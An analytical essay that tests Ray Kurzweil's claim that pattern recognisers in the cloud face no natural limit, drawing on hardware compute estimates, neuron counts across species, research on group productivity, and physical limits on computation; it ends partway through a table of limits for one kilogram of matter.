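# Billions or trillions of pattern recognisers in the cloud: is there a natural limit to machine intelligence?

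## The claim and what it counts

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist who worked for decades on speech and character recognition, proposed a theory of human thought in his 2012 book *How to Create a Mind*. According to the theory, people think with about 300 million small units in the outer layer of the brain, which he calls pattern recognisers, and the skull has no room for more. He used the theory to make a prediction about the cloud, the remote data centres that do most of the computing when somebody searches or translates on a phone. In *How to Make a Mind*, a magazine extract from the book, Kurzweil (2013) wrote that once people start thinking in the cloud "there will be no natural limits", and that they will be able to use billions or trillions of recognisers.

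The same sentence ends with the qualification that people will have "whatever the law of accelerating returns can provide at each point in time". Kurzweil argues that biological and technological evolution both speed up, and that their products grow exponentially in complexity and capability. He calls this the law of accelerating returns, and his main example is the amount of computing that a given sum of money buys. In his account, then, the available hardware limits the number of recognisers in any given year, but nothing comparable to the skull stops that limit from rising.

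That claim is about hardware. Kurzweil also draws the larger conclusion that intelligence will grow along with the hardware, which needs a different kind of evidence.

### The theory

The neocortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain and makes up about 80 per cent of the human brain. Interviewed by O'Keefe (2013) in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, Kurzweil described it as one module of roughly 100 neurons, repeated many times. Each module learns to recognise one pattern and passes its result up a hierarchy. Low modules respond to simple features such as the crossbar in a capital A. A module for the letter A takes the results of several stroke modules, and a module for a word takes the results of letter modules. Kurzweil puts the recognition of irony, beauty and humour near the top of the hierarchy.

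Signals also travel downwards, as predictions. A review of the book on the website Fourmilab gives the example of a reader who sees "appl" followed by a smudge. The word-level module already has a good match, so it sends a prediction of the next letter down to the letter level, and the reader reads the word easily. The process is probabilistic, and Kurzweil compares its mathematics to hierarchical hidden Markov models, a statistical method from his speech-recognition work that infers layers of hidden structure, such as syllables and words, from a noisy signal.

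He holds that every part of the neocortex runs the same algorithm. His evidence is that one region can take over the work of another. People blind from birth use the area that normally handles visual edges and shading to process language. He told O'Keefe that this view goes against the spirit of much of neuroscience, and many neuroscientists do object to it. The claim matters for the argument about machines because a single repeated part is easy to multiply. If the brain ran hundreds of different algorithms, an engineer would have to work out each one before making more.

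The neocortex builds the hierarchy from experience after birth, and Kurzweil thinks it can master only one or two conceptual levels at a time, each resting on the level below. He would also add some components that are not recognisers. Du Castel (2015), in *Pattern activation/recognition theory of mind*, summarises the theory as millions of recognisers plus modules that check, organise and augment them, and proposes treating those extra functions as patterns of patterns too.

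Life Club's *How to Create a Mind Summary and Review* reproduces the arithmetic behind the figure of 300 million pattern recognisers. The neocortex has about 500,000 columns of about 60,000 neurons each, or 30 billion neurons in total, and dividing by 100 neurons per recogniser gives 300 million. The result depends on the assumed size of a recogniser. If each had 1,000 neurons, the same brain would hold 30 million.

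Like a biological neocortex, a digital one would need many rounds of education to learn a skill. But only one machine would have to go through them, because Kurzweil writes that it could then share what it had learned with all the others immediately.

### The argument in steps

Put in order, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. The skull holds human beings to about 300 million pattern recognisers, and this restricts what they can think and learn.
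2. When evolution last added neocortex, the extra quantity produced a qualitative leap: language, art, science.
3. Recognisers in the cloud do not have to fit inside a skull.
4. So more recognisers will produce further leaps.

The evidence for the leap is a single episode. Kurzweil told O'Keefe that additional quantity made it possible, and he may be right, but one case cannot show whether quantity always has this effect or had it only once, at a particular size. The introduction to *How to Create a Mind* is consistent with both readings. It describes the human neocortex as having reached a threshold of sophistication and capacity, but a species could cross one such threshold without there being a second further on.

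The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that recognisers beyond the 300 millionth do something useful. Kurzweil's own account gives some reason for caution. He expects a digital brain to hold many duplicates of common patterns, which makes recognition more robust, but says it will need rules to limit duplication, because duplicates of simple patterns can use up too much memory. A system with a trillion recognisers could also have a far wider choice of patterns at each level of its hierarchy, but if the hierarchy learns one level at a time, each level would still have to wait for the one before.

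### What a recogniser would be in a machine

The leading AI systems since 2012 have been large neural networks, which are not built from 100-neuron modules. Three things in them could stand in for a recogniser.

The closest match to a "pattern recogniser" is a small unit or learned feature inside one neural network, so more recognisers in this sense means a bigger network. The network passes numbers through layers of simple units. During training, some units, or combinations of units, come to respond to particular patterns in the input, such as an edge in a picture or a topic in a text. Later layers build on earlier ones, much as letters are built from strokes.

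An expert is a larger part of a model, a sub-network that switches on only for some inputs. Developers can therefore add experts without adding much computation per input. An expert contains far more than 100 units and need not correspond to any pattern a person could name.

One could also count copies, meaning running instances of a trained model. A copy resembles a whole neocortex more than a module. Kurzweil's remark about instant sharing fits copies almost literally, because they all run on the same weights, the numbers set by training. Each copy can use whatever the model learned in training as soon as it starts, but a thousand copies start with no more learned knowledge than one.

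Copies are hard to count. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, points out that software has no fixed tie to particular hardware, that people can clone or fork it, and that one model on one cluster of chips might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends. He therefore counts the roles that users see. He includes only "digital minds", AI systems with traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence, and estimates there could be hundreds of millions of them by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. The 95 per cent interval spans several orders of magnitude.

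Kurzweil moves between enlarging one mind and multiplying minds. He told O'Keefe about a person who wants a billion or 10 billion extra recognisers for a few seconds to do a complex search, and gets them from the cloud, which enlarges that person's single hierarchy. The passage about sharing skills concerns many separate hierarchies. An experiment that makes one network bigger is relevant to the extra recognisers but provides little evidence about many copies.

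### What the limit is a limit on

"Natural limit" is just as ambiguous. It can mean a cap on the number of learners that anyone can run. The skull imposes such a cap, and Kurzweil denies that the cloud does. It can also mean diminishing returns, with each added learner contributing less than the last. Or it can mean a ceiling on intelligence itself, a level of performance that no system can exceed, however many learners it has and however well they work together.

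Noughts and crosses has a ceiling of this last kind. A child who knows the game can always force a draw, and a trillion recognisers can do no better against a careful opponent. It is much less obvious whether science, engineering or persuasion has a ceiling near human level. Removing the cap on the number of recognisers doesn't settle that question, or how much the next billion would contribute.

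### Counting to a trillion

On the question-and-answer page for How to Create a Mind, Kurzweil estimates that matching human performance takes about 10^14 calculations per second. Divided among his 300 million modules, that is about 3.3 × 10^5 calculations per second each. At that rate, a trillion modules would need about 3.3 × 10^17 calculations per second.

NVIDIA lists the peak speed of its H100, a chip for AI work, at 1,979 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number formats common in AI. According to a footnote in an early datasheet from NVIDIA (2024), this figure assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Without sparsity the speed is half as high, about 990 trillion, or 9.9 × 10^14. One chip could therefore do the arithmetic for about three billion recognisers, ten times Kurzweil's figure for a human brain, and a trillion recognisers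 would take roughly 340 chips. At up to 700 watts each, those chips would draw about 240 kilowatts, not counting cooling.

Machines had passed the lower end of "billions or trillions" before the book came out. Kurzweil notes that the fastest supercomputer of 2012, IBM's Sequoia, ran at about 10^16 calculations per second. By the same division, that is 30 billion recognisers, or enough for a hundred human neocortices. This hardware did not produce a leap in machine intelligence. Kurzweil's explanation is that AI researchers generally did not use the most powerful supercomputers, their programs could not yet build a hierarchy for themselves as the brain does, and nobody had worked out how to educate such a system. He adds that even a perfect emulation of a neocortex, with all 300 million recognisers, would do nothing useful without an education.

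The count depends on Kurzweil's figure for the brain, and he has given several. His 10^14 agrees with an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who took the calculations that a computer vision program needs to match the retina and scaled them up to the whole brain. Kurzweil's other figures are higher. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) cites two figures from his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, 10^16 for a machine that reproduces what each brain region does and about 10^19 for one that emulates every synapse (a junction between neurons).

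The most careful survey is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimation. He finds 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second plausible, thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed below 10 per cent. Later work has not narrowed this range much. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 and gives the range in the literature as 10^15 to 10^17, on the ground that there is no canonical answer to how much computation a brain does. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from Carlsmith's 10^15, raises it to about 3 × 10^16 because the brain is so efficient, and allows a factor of 100 on either side.

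| Operations per second for one brain | Whose estimate | H100 chips for a trillion recognisers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Low end for Carlsmith | 34 |
| 10^14 | How to Create a Mind; Moravec | 340 |
| 10^15 | Probably enough, for Carlsmith | 3,400 |
| 10^16 | *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 34,000 |
| 10^17 | High end for both Carlsmith and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 340,000 |
| 10^19 | Every synapse, in *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* | 34 million |

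For estimates up to 10^17, one large data centre can do the arithmetic of a trillion recognisers. For the larger estimates in the table it cannot, and some estimates are higher still. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) calls the hardware requirements for emulation "radically uncertain" and cites a 2008 roadmap whose figures run from 10^15 to 10^30, depending on how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. But anyone who thinks every synapse or molecule matters has already given up Kurzweil's theory. That theory treats the module as the unit and allows its insides to be simplified, and on those terms engineers have already passed the count.

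They have passed it only in raw operations, which are not working recognisers. Memory is the nearest obstacle. Kurzweil estimates that a whole neocortex needs 20 billion bytes, or 67 bytes per module, so a trillion modules would need 67 trillion bytes. An H100 holds 80 billion bytes, so a trillion modules would take about 830 chips to store, compared with 340 to compute. Kurzweil's storage estimate is also very low, and the lowest figure in the 2008 roadmap is some 30,000 times higher. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes for its synaptic weights. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so he had to regenerate the anatomy of the simulated brain at every time step.

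Software and training are larger obstacles. Carlsmith's estimates all assume the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. Training a system also takes far more computation than running it. He gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 operations to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. A data centre with room for a trillion recognisers may be far too small to train them.

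Still, none of this imposes a fixed cap, as the skull does on the brain. Shiller, who considers copies rather than modules, also thinks compute is unlikely to be a hard limit on their number. He expects the number to depend more on how interested people are in such systems, how comfortable they are with them and how much they feel they need them. The open questions are how much each additional learner adds and whether performance has a ceiling.

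### Shapes of return

A simple model puts the joint output of N learners at N^λ, where λ, the parallel exponent, measures how well the work divides. At λ = 1, twice as many learners produce twice the output. At λ = 0.5, doubling the output takes four times as many learners, and at λ = 0.1 it takes about a thousand times as many.

Returns may be logarithmic rather than a power of N, so that each doubling of the workforce adds the same amount. They may also saturate, approaching a ceiling as workers are added. The table compares these shapes for a jump from one worker to a million, and for Kurzweil's jump from 300 million recognisers to a trillion, a roughly 3,300-fold increase. The saturating curve is an arbitrary example with its ceiling at 101 times the output of one worker.

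| Shape | Output of N workers | From one to a million | From 300 million to a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (λ = 1) | N | 1,000,000 times | 3,300 times |
| Power law (λ = 0.5) | N^0.5 | 1,000 times | 58 times |
| Logarithmic | One equal step per doubling | About 20 steps | About 12 steps |
| Saturating | 101N / (N + 100) | About 101 times | Almost nothing |

These are hard to tell apart in small trials. On the saturating curve, ten workers produce 9.2 times the output of one. An experimenter who stopped there would report a λ of about 0.96 and might conclude that the work divides almost perfectly. But a thousand workers produce only 92 times the output of one, and the next 999,000 add only nine times the output of one. An experimenter could also underestimate how well the work divides, if the first few workers get in each other's way and better organisation would have fixed that.

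These curves measure output as an amount of work, but Kurzweil predicts new kinds of ability, on the scale of language or science, which λ does not measure. At λ = 1, a million clerks process a million times as many forms as one clerk, but they may still be unable to do anything that one clerk could not do with enough time. A new kind of ability could appear on the logarithmic curve, if one of the twelve steps crossed a threshold, and might never appear on the linear one.

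## Evidence from brains and human groups

Kurzweil's only example of such a threshold is the growth of the human neocortex. If humans crossed it through quantity alone, brains with more cortical neurons should generally outperform brains with fewer, across species and perhaps among people.

### Fewer recognisers than Kurzweil counted

Kurzweil's figure of 300 million recognisers for humans is too high. He assumed 30 billion neurons in the neocortex and 100 neurons per recogniser. Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted about 16 billion neurons in 2009, which makes 160 million recognisers. A review, *The uniqueness of the human brain*, compares three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, or roughly 100 to 210 million recognisers. Individuals in those studies ranged from 7.2 to 32 billion neurons, so 300 million recognisers would fit only somebody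 near the top of the highest study. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) also questions the usual figure of 86 billion neurons for the whole brain and puts the plausible range at 61 to 99 billion.

The correction makes little difference to the hardware needed. At Kurzweil's estimate of 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain, a trillion recognisers would need about 630 H100 chips instead of 340.

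### Elephants, whales and apes

An African elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human one, so weight alone cannot explain what humans can do. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) tested whether the number of neurons could. The researchers broke down the tissue in detergent until only loose, evenly mixed cell nuclei remained, then stained the nuclei and estimated the total from counts in small samples. They found 257 billion neurons in one elephant's brain, three times the human number, but 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The elephant's cortex had twice the mass of a human cortex but only a third as many neurons.

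Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37.2 billion neocortical neurons, almost twice as many as the same method gives for humans. They used stereology, counting cells under a microscope at sampled sites and scaling up to the volume of the cortex. They concluded that the number of cortical neurons does not explain human superiority, at least over whales.

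Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, dispute such counts. An earlier stereological study had estimated that the minke whale has 12.8 billion cortical neurons, but they found 3.2 billion using the detergent method. They attribute the difference to thin sampling in the earlier study, which by their reckoning counted at most 215 neurons per brain, less than one for each site examined. The two methods give roughly similar counts for other brain cells, which are far more common and so easier to sample. From the pattern in related land animals, they expect a pilot whale to have only about 3 billion cortical neurons.

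The table uses the counts and estimates that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues give, except for the higher pilot whale figure, and divides them by 100.

| Species | Cortical neurons | Recognisers, at 100 neurons each |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 16.3 billion | 163 million |
| Gorilla, orangutan | 8–9 billion | 80–90 million |
| Chimpanzee | 6–7 billion | 60–70 million |
| African elephant | 5.6 billion | 56 million |
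| Minke whale | 3.2 billion | 32 million |
| Baboon | 2.9 billion | 29 million |
| Pilot whale | 37.2 billion, or about 3 billion | 372 million, or about 30 million |

The lower whale counts look more credible, though the minke figure comes from doubling a count of half of one animal's brain. Mortensen and colleagues examined ten pilot whales and calculated a sampling error of about 8 per cent, but they too counted only about 200 neurons in each neocortex. Nobody has published a detergent count for a pilot whale. If the stereological count is right, pilot whales have more than twice as many recognisers as humans but have produced no science. Kurzweil's premise requires humans to have the most cortical neurons of any species in the table, which they do if that count is wrong.

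Researchers have also changed which neurons they count. Before the elephant study, Herculano-Houzel had proposed that ability follows the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum. Elephants have far more of these than humans do. Her group attributed the extra cerebellar neurons to the trunk and to very low-pitched calls, and kept the cortical count as the measure of ability. The later whale study gives particular weight to neurons in the "associative" areas of cortex, which combine information from several sources. Each revision may be correct, but a measure that researchers have adjusted to fit the cases is weaker evidence than one they fixed in advance.

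Neurons may not be equivalent across species either. Those in the minke whale's cortex have fewer branches and points of contact than a giraffe's, and they contain a protein that suggests they use some of their energy to make heat. Ability is just as hard to compare. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains*, a 2026 review, argues that large-brained primates can't meaningfully be described as uniformly "more intelligent" than other mammals.

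Comparing humans with other primates avoids some of these difficulties and gives Kurzweil his best support. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the human brain has the proportions expected of a primate brain with its number of neurons, and only that number is remarkable. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* attributes the expansion of the human cortex to additional columns of cells, and suggests that small changes in gene regulation that prolong growth before birth may be enough to produce it.

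So a modest genetic change may have added a lot more of the same tissue. Humans have about two and a half times as much as chimpanzees, which is a little more than one doubling. Going from 163 million recognisers to a trillion would take between twelve and thirteen doublings, and no animal gives evidence of what the later doublings would do.

### Brain volume and test scores

Among people, brain volume correlates weakly with intelligence test scores. The largest meta-analysis, *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022), combined 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24. A person whose brain is larger than about 84 per cent of other people's would, on average, score three or four IQ points above the mean. Volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores.

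The estimated correlation between brain size and intelligence depends on which studies one includes and how one combines them. Pietschnig and colleagues ran the analysis in many defensible ways and got correlations from 0.10 to 0.37. They also found signs that researchers had reported strong results more often than weak ones, which would inflate the average. The first study to use brain scans had reported 0.51. A single large sample is less prone to these problems. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* cites a correlation of 0.276 among 18,426 people from UK Biobank, a British health database.

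According to that review, men and women also differ substantially in average brain size but hardly at all in average intelligence, probably because other features of structure and connectivity compensate. So more tissue seems to help a little, but better organisation can make up for having less. Volume is only a rough measure of the number of neurons, and human brains vary far too little in size to test what a thousandfold increase would do.

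### What a bigger brain costs

Energy supply limits brain size, as does the skull. According to *Econeurobiology and brain development in children*, the human brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its daily energy. The brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons. On that basis, a human brain with ten times as many neurons would use twice as much energy as the whole body does now. A gorilla, whose brain has about 30 billion neurons, already has to eat for about eight hours a day. Human ancestors may have escaped this limit by cooking, which makes food easier to digest and yields more calories from it.

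Wiring grows faster than the number of parts it connects. If every neuron had a direct line to every other, doubling the neurons would roughly quadruple the lines. Brains avoid this by keeping most connections short, but the long ones still take up a growing share of space as brains get larger. Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski found in 2000 that across mammals the volume of white matter, which consists mostly of long-distance fibres, grows roughly as the 1.23 power of the volume of grey matter, where most of the cell bodies are. Doubling the grey matter thus multiplies the white matter by about 2.3. In the elephant that Herculano-Houzel and colleagues examined, white and grey matter weighed almost the same.

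Signals also take longer to travel along long fibres. At 10 metres per second, a signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel 10 centimetres. Thicker fibres conduct faster, but they take up more room, which pushes everything else further apart. James Ringo and colleagues suggested in 1994 that in large brains the delay between the two hemispheres leads each to do more of its processing alone. If they are right, a larger brain works less like one big hierarchy and more like several smaller ones that exchange results.

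Skull size and the energy neurons use both limit how many neurons a brain can have, without making each additional neuron less useful. Wiring and signal delays do reduce what each additional neuron can contribute, because it has to exchange signals with the others to be useful.

### Disputes over the uniform module

Kurzweil's argument also requires the added tissue to consist of copies of one part. Christof Koch, chief scientific officer of the Allen Institute for Brain Science, rejected this in his review for *Science*. Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year* quotes passages in which Koch writes that brains consist of hundreds of distinct types of nerve cell, connected by elaborate wiring rules, rather than billions of "identical LEGO blocks". He also accuses Kurzweil of elementary mistakes, such as confusing the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, with cortex.

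A repeated circuit could include many types of cell, since every module might contain the same mixture. But a module of 100 neurons cannot contain hundreds of types, so this would work only if most of those types are found outside the neocortex. Prospect's *Delusions of a "besotted technophile"* (2013) traces the 100-neuron unit to the neuroscientist Henry Markram's work and treats Kurzweil's use of it as speculation.

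The psychologist Gary Marcus titled his *New Yorker* review "Ray Kurzweil's Dubious New Theory of Mind". Danaylov (2012) notes in *Gary Marcus on AI* that Marcus regards the mind as a kluge, a clumsy collection of parts that works well enough. On that view, there may be no single part that an engineer could multiply to increase intelligence.

The idea of a uniform cortex has stronger scientific backing than these reviews might suggest. In the 1950s Vernon Mountcastle discovered that cells stacked in a vertical column through a cat's cortex respond to the same kind of touch. In 1978 he proposed that the whole neocortex performs one basic operation, and that areas differ mainly in what they connect to. Mriganka Sur's group found support for this proposal in young ferrets by redirecting signals from the eyes to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. Cells there came to respond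 to the orientation of lines, much as cells in visual cortex do, and the animals could use the area to see.

In a 2005 review responding to Mountcastle's tradition, Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams called the column "a structure without a function". For example, some squirrel monkeys have clear columns for the left and right eye and others have hardly any, with no obvious difference in how well they see. In the elephant study, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues report about 10,800 neurons beneath each square millimetre of cortex in the elephant, 80,000 in humans and 123,000 in the squirrel monkey. They conclude that evolution does not enlarge the cortex simply by laying identical columns side by side.

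Together these findings suggest that the cortex can learn many kinds of pattern with similar machinery, which is the part of Kurzweil's theory that matters most for machines. They do not support his figure of 100 neurons per pattern recogniser. Without an agreed unit, an estimate of 160 million recognisers is as arbitrary as one of 300 million, and anatomists can check only the number of neurons.

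In an exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Colin McGinn objects to the word "recogniser". He argues that people recognise, read and think, while neurons only enable them to do so, and that crediting neurons with these acts means imagining a little person, or homunculus, inside the head. The Cambridge neuroscientist Joe Herbert replies that assemblies of neurons do recognise things, even if nobody can yet explain how. Both accept that mental activity depends on the brain. Even if McGinn is right and 300 million recognisers are not 300 million small minds, having more of them might still make one mind more capable.

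### Adding people

Groups provide the other natural experiment, since each new member adds a complete brain. Around the 1880s the French agricultural engineer Max Ringelmann measured how hard men pulled and pushed, alone and together. In the figures psychologists usually reproduce from his work, each man in a pair did 93 per cent of what one man did alone, falling to 77 per cent in a group of four and 49 per cent in a group of eight. Eight men together therefore did the work of 3.9 men working alone, the same as seven did.

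No single exponent describes even this simple task. Fitting the power law N^λ gives a λ of about 0.9 for the step from one man to two, 0.66 from one to eight, and zero from seven to eight.

Ringelmann mainly blamed poor coordination, because the men did not all pull at the same instant. In 1974 Alan Ingham and colleagues separated the effect of coordination from that of motivation by blindfolding volunteers and placing helpers behind them who only pretended to pull. The volunteers pulled less hard when they believed others were pulling too, even though they had nobody to coordinate with.

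Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he set out what is now called Brooks's law, which holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop work to train the newcomers, and some tasks have to wait for others however many people are free. People also have to communicate with more colleagues. Ten people who all need to talk to one another form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. Brooks admitted that his law was an oversimplification. Managers can reduce the number of pairs by dividing a project into parts with clear boundaries, but someone has to choose those boundaries well.

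Research depends less on everybody finishing together, and larger teams do seem to have advantages there. In 2007, Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi examined 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. They found that teams were producing a growing share of the work, and that this work received more citations than work by individuals. In 2019, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans compared teams of different sizes, using more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. Small teams more often produced work that later authors cited in place of what came before it, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas. People choose a team to suit a problem, so we cannot infer from these patterns what would happen if a small team hired more members.

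Economists need a value of λ for a whole country's researchers. In Charles Jones's growth model of 1995, λ falls below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work. In 1993, Samuel Kortum reported estimates that patents rise in proportion to research spending raised to a power between 0.1 and 0.6. Doubling the spending would then yield 7 to 52 per cent more patents. But patents are a poor measure of ideas. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and colleagues use λ = 1 as their starting case in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020).

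λ is hard to estimate from the number of researchers and the pace of progress alone, because duplicated work and harder problems have similar effects. Bloom and colleagues calculate that doubling the density of computer chips at the usual pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If λ is 1, each doubling has become 18 times as hard. If λ is 0.5, the larger workforce supplies only about four times the effective effort, so each doubling has become about four times as hard and duplication accounts for the rest of the increase.

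### Did groups make the leap?

Three researchers at Google, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), disagree with Kurzweil about where the human leap in intelligence came from. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, they argue that earlier leaps came from new social units rather than better individual brains. In their account, primate intelligence grew with the size of the social group. Language then let each generation build on the last, and writing, law and bureaucracy extended this to institutions that outlast their members. For example, a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding the economy they helped to run.

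Human brains reached roughly their present size by about 300,000 years ago, but writing is about 5,000 years old and modern science is only a few centuries old. Extra neocortex may have been necessary for science, but it cannot explain why science appeared when it did.

Their case is weaker for the earlier steps. Chimpanzees also live in groups but have built far less on what previous generations learned, so some change in individual brains probably had to come first. The link between group size and primate intelligence is also disputed. When Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species in 2017, diet predicted brain size better than social life did.

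Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. Like Kurzweil, they envisage very large numbers, but they think the benefit will depend on roles, rules and institutions. They also cite their own finding that some AI models reason better by simulating an argument between several points of view within a single chain of thought. This supports the value of disagreement, though it also suggests that one model can get some of the benefit on its own.

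In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, the network scientist Petter Holme replied that groups also have mechanisms of collective stupidity. His examples are the public debate about AI and the diminishing returns of academic science. He suggests that humanity may have benefited from a surplus of collective intelligence until now, and may have reached a point where collective stupidity cancels it out. In that case, AI trained on human knowledge might reach the same limit. He does not claim to know that this has happened, and would prefer researchers to stop arguing from analogies with human society, including the ones he makes himself.

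The return on science is weaker evidence for Holme's wall than it first appears. A field can slow down because its members get in one another's way or because they have already made the easier discoveries, and only the first is collective stupidity. His objection to the analogy is harder to answer, because Sumerian institutions worked with people who had different experiences, interests and memories, while a trillion copies of one model might have much less information to exchange.

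### From brains and teams to machines

Machines would avoid some of the causes of loss in human groups. A new copy needs no training in what the model already knows, which largely removes one of the causes Brooks gave. Tasks that depend on one another would still have to be done in order, and a large group would still need to divide the work and combine the results. Copies would probably also share more mistakes with one another than people do, a problem that rope-pulling experiments can't measure.

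The main difficulty with brains is that evolution changed many things at once. Humans differ from chimpanzees in diet, length of childhood and vocal control as well as in the number of cortical neurons, and no experimenter can add neurons to a chimpanzee while holding the rest fixed. Researchers can change the size of an artificial network while keeping the training data and learning method the same. They can also test a range of sizes far wider than the about tenfold difference between a rhesus monkey's cortex and a human's.

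## Theory: ceilings set by physics and mathematics

Some results in physics and mathematics hold for every possible computer, including machines that nobody has built and no experiment can yet test. Physics limits how many operations a machine can perform and how quickly its parts can exchange results, and mathematics limits what it can achieve however many operations it performs.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

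In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat that a computer must give off when it erases one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question:

E = k_B T ln 2

Here T is the temperature in kelvin and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature (300 K) the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Before the erasure, the memory cell could be in either of two states, and afterwards it is always in the same one. The basic laws of motion never merge two states into one, so the difference between them must pass into the random movement of nearby molecules, which is heat.

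Current chips use far more energy than this. By NVIDIA's specifications, a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin chips performs at most 2 × 10^21 operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which works out at 5 × 10^-14 joules per operation. That is about 17 million times the Landauer bound for erasing one bit, but each operation erases more than one. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, puts the number of bits erased at between N and N log N for N-bit numbers. That is four to eight bits for 4-bit numbers, so the chips still use two to four million times the minimum energy.

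Some of the excess arises in the logic gates, the small circuits that combine bits. According to *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a modern gate uses between a thousand and a million times the Landauer bound each time it switches. Moving data also takes up much of a chip's energy, just as connections take up much of a large brain's volume. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives typical figures of about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules) for a 16-bit operation, 600 for sending one bit across the chip, and about 5,000 for fetching one bit from memory.

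Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips could eventually reach about 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023. They allow for wires, leaking current and the extra energy that a transistor needs to hold a bit reliably, which they put at 10 to 100 times the Landauer bound. They aimed for accuracy only to within a factor of ten. A trillion recognisers would run on about 70 watts at that efficiency, assuming Kurzweil's figure of 10^14 calculations per second for a brain.

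Energy would eventually limit the number of copies. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* calculates how much AI computing humanity could run on all the energy it now uses, about 2 × 10^13 watts. Taking a brain as 10^16 operations per second, this would support about two billion brains' worth of computation at a realistic efficiency for 2026, or about nine trillion at the efficiency ceiling for conventional chips.

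The Landauer bound applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate takes two bits and returns one, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A NOT gate loses nothing, because its input is always the opposite of its output. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation using only steps that can be run backwards. A Toffoli gate, for example, passes its first two inputs through unchanged and flips the third only if both are 1. If the third input starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and no information is lost. In principle a circuit made of such gates can recover the energy it puts into each step.

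According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), reversible computing is the only way around the Landauer bound, and it also requires circuits that change state gently enough to lose almost no energy. Engineers have not achieved this yet. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites a superconducting adder from 2019 that lost 24 k_B T per junction, about 35 times the Landauer bound at its operating temperature. Superconducting circuits also need refrigeration, which uses additional energy. Even a perfectly reversible computer would have to erase bits to correct its errors.

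### One kilogram at the limit

Energy also limits the speed of computation. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann proposed that a mass m cannot process more than mc²/h bits per second, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. Critics objected that he had misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time.

In 1998 Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved a similar limit more rigorously. A machine computes by moving between distinguishable states. They showed that a quantum system whose average energy is E above its lowest possible level needs at least h/4E seconds to reach a state perfectly distinguishable from its starting state. A system that alternates between two states can therefore make up to 4E/h changes per second. One that runs through a long sequence of new states can make up to 2E/h, or about 3 ×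 10^33 per second for each joule. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies every system that reaches the limit exactly, and finds that a quantum bit with any noise in its state cannot.

In 1981, Jacob Bekenstein used the physics of black holes to derive a limit on information storage. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is h/2π. The table applies each formula to one kilogram of matter, with E = mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules.

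| Limit | Formula | One kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Bremermann: bits processed per second | mc²/h | 1.4 × 10^50 |
| Margolus-Levitin: new states per second in a long sequence | 2E/h | 2.7 × 10^50 |
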